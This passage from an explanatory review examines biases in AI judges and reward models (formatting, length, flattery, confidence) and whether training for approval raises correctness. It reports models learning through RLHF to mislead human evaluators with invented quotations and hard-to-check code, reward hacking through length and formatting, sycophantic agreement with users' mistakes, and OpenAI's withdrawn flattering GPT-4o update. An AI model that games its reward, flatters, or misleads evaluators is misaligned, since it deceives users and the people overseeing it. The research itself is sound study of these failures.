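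Stronger evidence comes from SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark), which the same team assembled from 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. All its questions have known answers. The team scored three models before and after preference optimization, a training stage in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For all three, the Arena-Hard-Auto score rose and the world knowledge score fell. The model from the rewriting experiment went from 18.0 to 40.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto, while its world knowledge score fell from 23.6% to 21.8%. Its safety score rose by five points, so the judge may have rewarded some real improvement, but no SOS-Bench score came close to doubling, as the Arena-Hard-Auto score did.

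Arena-Hard-Auto's ranking of leading models also agreed only weakly with the rankings from LiveBench and HELM, which grade against known answers. Replacing its carefully chosen questions with ones from internet forums such as AskHistorians had little effect on the ranking. Feuer and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores depend only modestly on the subject of the questions.

### What newer judges give weight to

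Those judges are now at least two years old. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, examined 21 newer ones, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Gemma 4 but no GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They did not alter any answers. Each judge compared 50,013 pairs of existing answers, once overall and then separately on 87 attributes, such as which answer was more verbose or more assertive. A reading counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. A regression then estimated how well each attribute predicted the judge's overall choices:

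$$P(\text{judge prefers A}) = \text{logistic}(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})$$

Each d is 1 if the judge finds more of the attribute in answer A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no consistent reading. The further a weight w is from zero, the more the attribute helps to predict the choice. The table gives the average absolute value of some weights, scaled so that the mean over all attributes is 1. The last column shows how often two judges who preferred different answers still agreed on which answer had more of the attribute.

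| Attribute | Size of weight | Agreement despite opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.37 | 92% |
| Correct final answer | 3.94 | 66% |
| Sycophancy | 1.72 | 84% |
| Factual accuracy | 1.15 | 64% |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 93% |
| Assertiveness | 0.64 | 85% |
| Formatting | 0.41 | 85% |

A correct final answer has about five times the weight of verbosity, apparently reversing the 2024 result. Judges may well have improved, but the two studies measured different things. Verbose answers tend to be more detailed and elaborate, and the regression splits the credit among these overlapping attributes, so the weight for verbosity alone probably understates the influence of length. Judges also gave a consistent reading for verbosity in 65% of comparisons, but for the correct final answer in only 35%. Adjusting for this lowers the ratio to less than three to one.

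The larger problem is that the judges themselves assessed correctness. Judges with opposite verdicts nearly always agreed on which answer was wordier, but in a third of cases they disagreed about which had the more correct result, so at least one must have been wrong. This suggests that newer judges weigh errors heavily when they detect them, but often miss them.

Judges also differ a great deal from one another, so a test of one is weak evidence about another. When Cao and colleagues fitted every judge's choices to the same set of readings, formatting had the largest positive weight for Mistral Small, and empathy had more weight than correctness for Gemma 3 27B.

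### Formatting and padding

Between April and June 2025, Soumik tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. The answers in each pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used markdown formatting (headings, bullets and bold type). Soumik ran each pair in both orders. A second set of 50 pairs compared short answers with versions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had padded without adding facts. The first two columns of figures below are bias scores, and the last shows how often each judge picked markdown in a subset of 30 pairs.

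| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards length | Picked markdown (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |

Soumik and one volunteer judged the same 30 pairs to find out whether people share the AI judges' preference for markdown. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges picked it 17 to 40 percentage points more often.

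The human sample was very small, with two people, one of them the study's author, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is so far from 57% that the difference is probably real, but the difference looks less certain for Llama, at 73%. However, the comparison understates how one-sided Llama's preference was, because Llama picked prose only once and left the remaining pairs undecided, while the two people always chose a side.

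The preference also depended on the subject. For mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude picked markdown every time. For creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o leaned towards prose (−0.45). Headings can make a calculation easier to follow but rarely improve a story, so the judges may have partly favored what suits a reader, although they don't save time by skimming headings as human voters do.

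The results for length are less firm. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to ±0.28, so the scores for Claude and GPT-4o are compatible with no preference. In 16 of the pairs, the padded version came out shorter than the original, so the score counts the original as the longer answer. All five judges recognized when length was useful, picking the complete answer at least 88% of the time in 25 pairs where the other answer had been cut to about 40% of its length.

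### Overcorrecting for length

Developers of reward models know that the models prefer longer answers and have selected their training data to remove this preference. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this had worked, using school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct solution of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180 and a padded version of the correct one, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column shows the effect of a repair described below.

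| Reward model | Ordinary length | Padded | Padded, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, did no better than guessing when the solutions had similar lengths. Padding the correct solutions raised its success rate to 84%, because it preferred longer ones. It would have looked accurate on a test whose correct solutions happened to be longer.

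The four newer models had the opposite problem. Padding the correct solution more than doubled the share of pairs in which AllenAI's model, the worst affected, favored the wrong one, from 19% to 44%. Even that model still preferred the correct solution more often than not. Some of the increase could be due to mistakes in the padding, which a small Llama model wrote.

On RewardBench 2, which covers a broader set of requests, the same four models still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations between length and score from 0.27 to 0.47. A single overall measure of length bias would therefore have missed the penalty in mathematics.

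Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the models without retraining them. A reward model represents each text internally as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these numbers for padded and for ordinary correct solutions, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction p that roughly represents verbosity. They then removed that component before the model calculated its score:

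$$h_{\text{repaired}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Three of the four newer models regained at least 70% of the accuracy they had lost to padding. DeBERTa's accuracy returned to chance, as it should for a model that had only been measuring length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a more realistic test, each model picked the best of 64 solutions to new problems, and the repair raised the share of correct picks only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length bias had apparently caused few wrong picks in that setting.

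### Confident, vague and agreeable answers

Fein and colleagues also tested expressed confidence by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some multiple-choice answers. Adding the phrase to the correct answer made the reward models score it above a directly stated wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. When both answers were wrong, the models usually scored the direct one higher, although admitting doubt is more useful in that case. The same kind of repair brought the average penalty for doubt close to zero in every model.

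This is compatible with Cao and colleagues' finding that the judges they studied gave assertiveness a below-average weight. Their pairs of answers differed in many ways at once, whereas even a small weight can decide the verdict when two answers differ only in how certain they sound.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgments with people's on five features of answers: vagueness, jargon, sycophancy, length and lists. GPT-4o wrote a version of each answer with more of the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature, so both texts in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

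The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon, so random choices would have matched people at least as well. In this test, a vague answer might say that exercise "supports health", while a specific one would explain that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation. These answers make different claims, so vagueness changes content as well as presentation. A reward model that prefers the vague answer undervalues information, which is arguably worse than favoring headings. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may avoid penalties in training data because they are harder to prove wrong.

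On sycophancy, the AI judges differed from people more than the reward models did. The judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

Fein and colleagues tested a more harmful bias, agreement with a user's mistake, by adding a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a reward model had got right. The models then favored the answer that agreed with the user in 24 to 63% of cases. The fix that worked for length and doubt failed here because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. A user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence, so a model shouldn't always ignore it.

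### When people share the bias

Developers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with human votes, but a judge can agree with people and still be influenced by formatting. The models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs. People liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of pairs, their lowest rate for any feature.

Suppose human voters pick the answer with more formatting in 85 of 100 pairs, and formatting is unrelated to which answer is correct. A judge that always picks the answer with more formatting will agree with these voters 85% of the time, while a judge that always picks the correct answer will agree with them about 50% of the time. Anyone choosing between the two judges by agreement with the voters would therefore take the one that uses only formatting.

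AI judges and reward models are likely to share people's preferences because they learn from human choices. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Comparing a judge's choices with people's can reveal a bias that only the judge has, such as the preference for flattery. Finding a bias that people share requires pairs in which the better answer is known by some means other than human preference and the worse answer is at least as attractive.

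### How well the remedies work

Soumik tested several remedies against both standards, using 400 MT-Bench pairs with human votes and 200 LLMBar pairs in which one answer is attractive but clearly worse. Each cell gives the percentage-point change in the judge's agreement with the MT-Bench votes, then the change in its agreement with LLMBar's known correct choices.

| Judge | Swapping the order | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | All three |
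|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 / −7.5 | 0.0 / +0.5 | +0.2 / 0.0 | −0.5 / −7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 / −1.5 | +2.0 / +2.0 | +2.0 / +3.0 | +7.5 / +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 / −4.0 | +2.0 / 0.0 | +7.2 / +13.0 | +11.5 / +4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 / −6.5 | +2.2 / −8.0 | +1.0 / +4.0 | +4.5 / −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 / −11.1 | −1.0 / −1.5 | +0.4 / +3.0 | +0.7 / −8.1 |

Swapping the order means running the judge twice and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict. This increased every judge's agreement with the human votes on MT-Bench and reduced its agreement with LLMBar's answers, and ties explain much of both changes. People called a tie in 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, while most judges rarely did so on their own, so extra ties improved the match. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so every tie counts as a mistake. A tie does less harm than a vote for the worse answer,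 so the losses on LLMBar look worse than they are.

Swapping the order of the answers raised GPT-4o's share of ties on the MT-Bench pairs from 4% to 21%, so order affected many of its verdicts, even though none of the five judges showed a position bias above 0.04 when the two answers were identical. Swapping hardly reduced the preference for markdown, since a judge that favors headings will favor them in either position.

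A rubric fixes the criteria before the judge sees the answers, which makes it harder to choose criteria that suit a favorite. The measured benefits are small. Soumik used five general criteria, and no judge gained more than about two points on either test. Cao and colleagues used labeled examples to pick six criteria for each source of answer pairs, and four judges gained between 1.2 and 3.0 points. Even with a rubric, the judge usually decides how much each criterion counts.

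Step-by-step reasoning did best on LLMBar and didn't lower either score for any judge. It also reduced Claude's bias towards markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. In the padding test, however, GPT-4o's preference for the longer answer rose from −0.04 to 0.26, so a method that reduces one bias may increase another.

Combining all three remedies produced the highest agreement with human votes for three of the five judges. For one of those three, Llama, the same combination lowered accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%. Someone who tuned this judge on votes alone would have thought it had improved.

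A reference answer helps a judge catch errors it would otherwise miss. Arena-Hard-Auto's judge writes its own reference answer, which doesn't help when it contains the same mistake. A reference from a reliable source avoids this problem and should be most useful on questions of correctness, where the judges in Cao and colleagues' study disagreed most. But many open-ended requests have no single right answer, and a reference doesn't show which of two correct answers is better.

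Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Across all pairs of 19 judges in Cao and colleagues' data, both judges matched the reference label in 57% of cases, both contradicted it in 19%, and they disagreed with each other in 24%. The average judge therefore matched the label 69% of the time. If the judges' mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in about 9% of cases, half the actual rate. Hard questions and doubtful labels account for some of the excess, but a second judge evidently catches fewer errors than one might hope. A majority vote also can't remove a preference that all the judges share, so a panel of Soumik's five judges would still have favored markdown.

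Another approach is to keep a judge's readings of the 87 attributes but learn new weights for them from labeled examples. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. However, the outcome depends on the labels. The more verbose answer matched the label 79% of the time in Nectar, a collection labeled by AI, but only 27% of the time in a collection with labels from benchmarks. Learning the weights from Nectar could therefore make a judge reward length.

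Reward models can also learn from examples in which the version with the unwanted feature is labeled as worse. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on such examples, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

For formatting, Soumik recommends the simpler option of putting both answers into the same format before the judge reads them. This prevents headings from deciding the verdict, but the judge also can't give credit for a good table when the user asked for one.

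## Whether training for approval also raises correctness

Meta's tuning of Llama 4 Maverick for Arena's voters showed that training for approval can raise a model's ranking. To find out whether such training also makes answers more correct, researchers have to measure approval and correctness separately in the same model before and after training, so that differences between models can't explain the result.

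Most of this training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a model to imitate example answers, and they train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The first model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the model directly on people's choices.

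### Copying ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups reported that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had almost caught up with it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 requests without knowing which model wrote each one. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

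Accuracy did not improve on any of the benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and it fell on some. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17% | 20% |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
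| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

The models had learned mostly style from the general conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used a list 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained one did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same structure as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

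Some of the drop on Natural Questions may be an artifact of answer extraction, because the test requires an exact match and a model trained on conversations may put a correct name inside a sentence. The original models also often failed to follow instructions, so the crowd workers were partly rewarding a real gain in usefulness. The last row of the table shows that imitation can raise accuracy when the copied answers cover the knowledge being tested.

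In 2024, Feuer and colleagues found a similar split between an AI judge's score and world knowledge in a newer model, a preference-trained Llama 3 8B. Both studies used small models, which have more gaps in knowledge that a polished style can hide.

### Rewarding nothing but length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the gain from RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained Llama 7B models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on a technical forum (Stack) and artificially generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). Average answer length rose in all three, with the largest increase on WebGPT, from 100 to 230 tokens.

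"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If rewards rise only because answers get longer, the average rises overall but not within the groups. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained within the groups.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

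$$\text{reward} = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of that length scores 1, and one half as long scores 0.5. For the win rates below, a panel of AI judges compared each method with the model before RLHF.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
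| Win rate after rewarding only length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training with a reward that ignored content earned almost exactly as much approval as training with a reward learned from preferences. So the approval a model gains through ordinary RLHF is poor evidence that it learned anything about correctness.

The judges responded to more than length. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer texts than training for length did, but these texts won only about half the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to learn to write more descriptively. They didn't measure whether the added description was accurate.

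They also found a case in which answers didn't have to be longer to win approval. After they balanced the Stack data so that preferred answers weren't usually the longer ones, training produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. The same change made results worse on RLCD.

Newer models still tend to give longer answers after training, but developers have become better at controlling this. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that takes length into account raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. Extra length can't explain that gain, but tone and formatting could, because an AI judge awarded the score.

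MiniMax reports in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that its reward models preferred longer answers regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Fixes made before training often failed once training began, so its engineers monitored length throughout and recalibrated the reward model when answers started getting longer. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.533 to 0.468 and found no harm to reasoning or knowledge after training. That reduction is small, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if the preference were removed entirely.

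### The cheapest route to a higher reward

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict which answer people preferred. In about 50,000 Arena votes, 7.6% of preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of rejected ones, so giving some credit for bold text improves the predictions.

A reward model can learn to prefer formatted answers from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every answer with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer labeled as better. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs for each type of formatting.

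| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold version | Prefers list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. The bias was unusually easy to learn in this experiment because the other pairs had no formatted answers left. Ordinary data would contradict the bias with some pairs in which a plain answer beats a formatted one.

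Optimization then amplifies what the reward model has learned. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF:

$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{answer}) \propto P_{\text{before}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{\beta \times \text{reward}}$$

Here β is the strength of optimization. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to its reward, but the answer's final probability also depends on how often the model gave it before training.

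Suppose a model uses bold text in half of its answers and, independently, solves a certain hard problem once in 100 attempts. Suppose also that the reward model gives both the same bonus, large enough to multiply the odds of each by e, or about 2.72. Bold text then rises from 50% to 73% of answers, while correct solutions rise from 1% to 2.7% of attempts. If the reward model can't recognize a correct solution, the rate of correct solutions stays at 1%. Training can easily increase formatting because the model can already produce it on demand and a reward model can easily detect it.

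Real training only approximates the formula, but Zhang and colleagues observed the amplification directly. They used a reward model biased towards bold text and lists to train a version of Llama 3 8B. In one setup, the model wrote new answers and learned from their scores over several rounds. The first round, with 20,000 requests, added about as much formatting as a single pass of ordinary DPO over 60,000, and later rounds added more. For these runs, the researchers measured formatting and an AI judge's scores, so the results don't show whether correctness suffered.

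Penalizing one superficial feature that earns reward may push a model toward another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a recent reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both remained at their original levels, so the researchers attribute the higher confidence and lower trivia accuracy to the penalty. Very short answers may also have left the model less room to work out a fact.

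A developer who corrects a bias in the reward could easily miss that the problem has shifted to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scoring a fixed collection of answers cannot distinguish such a shift from a successful correction, because the trained model will write answers unlike those in the collection. They found that none of 30 published methods for correcting such biases came with enough reported evidence to distinguish the two. They recommend training models with the corrected reward and then checking length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

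### Evaluators who accept more wrong answers

A model that exploits a reward model's weaknesses won't necessarily fool people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether such a model does.

For the first task, a model based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the second task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run it on their own tests.

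The reading task used two reward models. The general one was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and the task-specific one on people's judgments of similar arguments. The programming reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. In the table, the error rate is how often evaluators misjudged an answer. The last column is the share of wrong answers they accepted on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

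| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than chance. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward.

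The trained reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by eye but passed the evaluators' simple tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full test set, while the earlier model's attempt passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

The reading result is now much weaker evidence than it first appeared. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the reward model never saw the passage. The model in training saw such a short extract that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. It couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have recognized a correct answer, so training could only make the answers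 sound more plausible. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then supplied the full text to both models, switched to Llama 3.1 and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. This reverses the original result for the general reward model, the only case they retested. Roughly 30% of the programming problems were also cut short, but they didn't rerun that experiment.

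The original team defends the set-up in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. It argues that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that real evaluators often lack time to check a long source. The second point has some merit, because people approve answers they cannot verify. But the 2024 paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention the missing text, which a developer would normally regard as a bug.

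The human study still shows that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained only to sound right. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that study, so we don't know whether the 28% of answers that remained wrong in their version had also become more convincing.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is consistent with the original finding. In its experiments, RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language it measured: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true statements that create a false impression. These categories describe how an answer misleads, and an answer can contain empty rhetoric without a factual error.

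### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that users had apparently liked. The update, which finished rolling out on April 25, 2025, flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

One of several changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because such feedback can favor agreeable answers.

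Before launch, the new model's results on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good. In an A/B test, a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the positive results and decided to launch the model.

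By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over behavior problems even when A/B results look good.

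This is strong evidence that approval can mislead even a developer with far more data than any of the studies above had. It is weaker evidence about correctness, because OpenAI published no accuracy figures for the two versions. OpenAI also changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the effect of the thumbs-up signal alone is unknown.

### When approval and correctness rise together

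Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment is the clearest example of approval and correctness rising together, although the approval came from a reward model. In a further run, they kept Llama 3.1 but gave it a truncated story and again withheld the story from the reward model. The reward still increased, but accuracy stayed close to chance. This suggests that both rose in the corrected experiment because access to the story allowed the model to produce correct answers and the reward model to recognize them.

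Training for approval can raise correctness only if the reward favors the correct answer. Shapira and colleagues tested whether it does by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeable answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

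The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. On questions where agreeing with the user's mistake earned a higher reward than correcting it, choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to repeat the mistake. On the other questions, it made a correction more likely. Over the full set, an RLHF-trained model still agreed with mistakes more often than the version before RLHF, even though correction earned the higher reward on most questions.

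The makeup of the training pairs also matters. According to *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), 85.2% of the pairs in one preference dataset differed only in style. Such pairs can't teach a model which facts are right, and if both answers are correct, training pushes the model away from a correct answer. In the paper's experiments, when models were trained on all the preference data at a commonly used learning rate, accuracy fell sharply late in the run with each of several training methods. Stopping earlier, making smaller adjustments or dropping pairs whose rejected answer was correct each reduced the loss of accuracy.

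Labeling the pairs by correctness avoids rewarding style for its own sake. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, their models became more accurate, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. But a more accurate model isn't always better at recognizing its mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), DPO on pairs with correct answers marked as preferred raised accuracy, but the model flagged only about 45% of its own errors when checking its work, down from 67.8%. Some of that drop may be because the errors that remain after training are harder to spot. The paper also suggests that learning to prefer answers marked as correct may make a model more confident on questions where it should express doubt.

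## Blinded grading by experts

Researchers in the training studies could check correctness because the questions had known answers. A marketing plan or a video can't be checked that way, so researchers usually ask people who do such work for a living to grade it. Blinded graders aren't told who or what produced the work, so a label can't trigger their distrust of AI or their admiration for a particular AI company.

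Blinding hides which model wrote a report, but an expert can still see how long the report is, how confident it sounds and whether its tables line up. In the attorney study, Claude wrote every draft, so graders couldn't favor one model over another, yet a longer rewrite of the weaker draft reversed the majority preference. Guarding against such effects depends on the graders' expertise and on how researchers set up the comparison.

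### GDPval's experts

OpenAI's GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, based on the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and takes an expert about seven hours on average. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each public task three times. Three experts from the occupation then compared each attempt with the human professional's work, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Experts needed 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task.

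Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but left style and content alone, and they acknowledge that experts may have been able to guess which piece was which. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, writes more confidently that the expert ranks the two pieces "without knowing which is which".

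A grader who notices such a habit may recognize a particular model, or just tell the machine's work from the human's. It's hard to say which models this would help. OpenAI ran the test and an Anthropic model won it, so favoritism toward OpenAI's models is not an obvious worry. Researchers could check the blinding by asking experts, after each verdict, who they think produced each piece of work. If the experts guessed no better than chance, the blinding would have worked.

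Experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables at least as good as the human professional's, the best result of the seven models. Claude was better at aesthetics, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at accuracy, which included following instructions carefully and calculating correctly. Claude led on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 led on plain text, which has little layout to judge. According to the experts' written reasons, Claude lost most often because it hadn't fully followed the instructions, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors.

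This doesn't quite show that experts put looks above accuracy. The analysis gave each loss at most one label, so a report with a wrong total and an ugly table could count under only one heading. Plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations than slide tasks do. And OpenAI ran Claude through Anthropic's own app to use its file-creation feature, so some of the polish may come from the app rather than the model.

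Work that loses a comparison can still be acceptable. When other experts reviewed a set of GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings, and in another 23% they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version.

### Getting rid of the black squares

More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained black squares, probably because it used characters that some fonts can't display. Patwardhan and colleagues tried to fix this and other faults with a long general instruction. It bans a special hyphen that displays badly on some computers and recommends safe fonts. It tells the model to convert every page or slide to an image and check for cut-off, overlapping or hard-to-read text. The model must also compare its files with the request and keep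 its accompanying message to four sentences.

The squares disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the share of runs in which the model looked at its own pages rose from 15% to 97%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

GPT-5's score changed without any new training. Which score is fairer depends on what someone wants to know. A test of finished work should count black squares against the model, because a client will send back a contract full of them. But a sentence about hyphens may be enough to remove the squares, so the repaired files give a better estimate of whether GPT-5 can analyze a contract. The damaged files hid a capability the model already had.

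If the next model avoids the hyphen by default, it could score higher on GDPval than its predecessor without being any better at law or accounting.

The PowerPoint errors are harder to dismiss. The instruction specified exactly what to look for, and the model nearly always checked, yet almost two thirds of the files still had egregious errors. A better instruction might have helped further, but delivering a broken slide after inspecting it looks like a limit on what the model can do, at least for jobs that involve making slides. Many GDPval requests also specify the format, so a formatting error in those cases is a failure to follow instructions.

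The results don't show how much of the five-point gain came from appearance. The instruction also called for correctness checks and less verbosity, and either could have won some comparisons. The researchers also tried letting the model fetch web pages and having a GPT-5 judge pick the best of four attempts, but they credit the five points to the instruction.

A cleaner experiment would be to replace only the faulty characters in the original files and have new experts grade them. Any rise in grades would then be due to replacing those characters. If the full instruction raised grades by more than that, the rest would have come from better checking, shorter text or tidier layout.

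### Video editors who had to watch to the end

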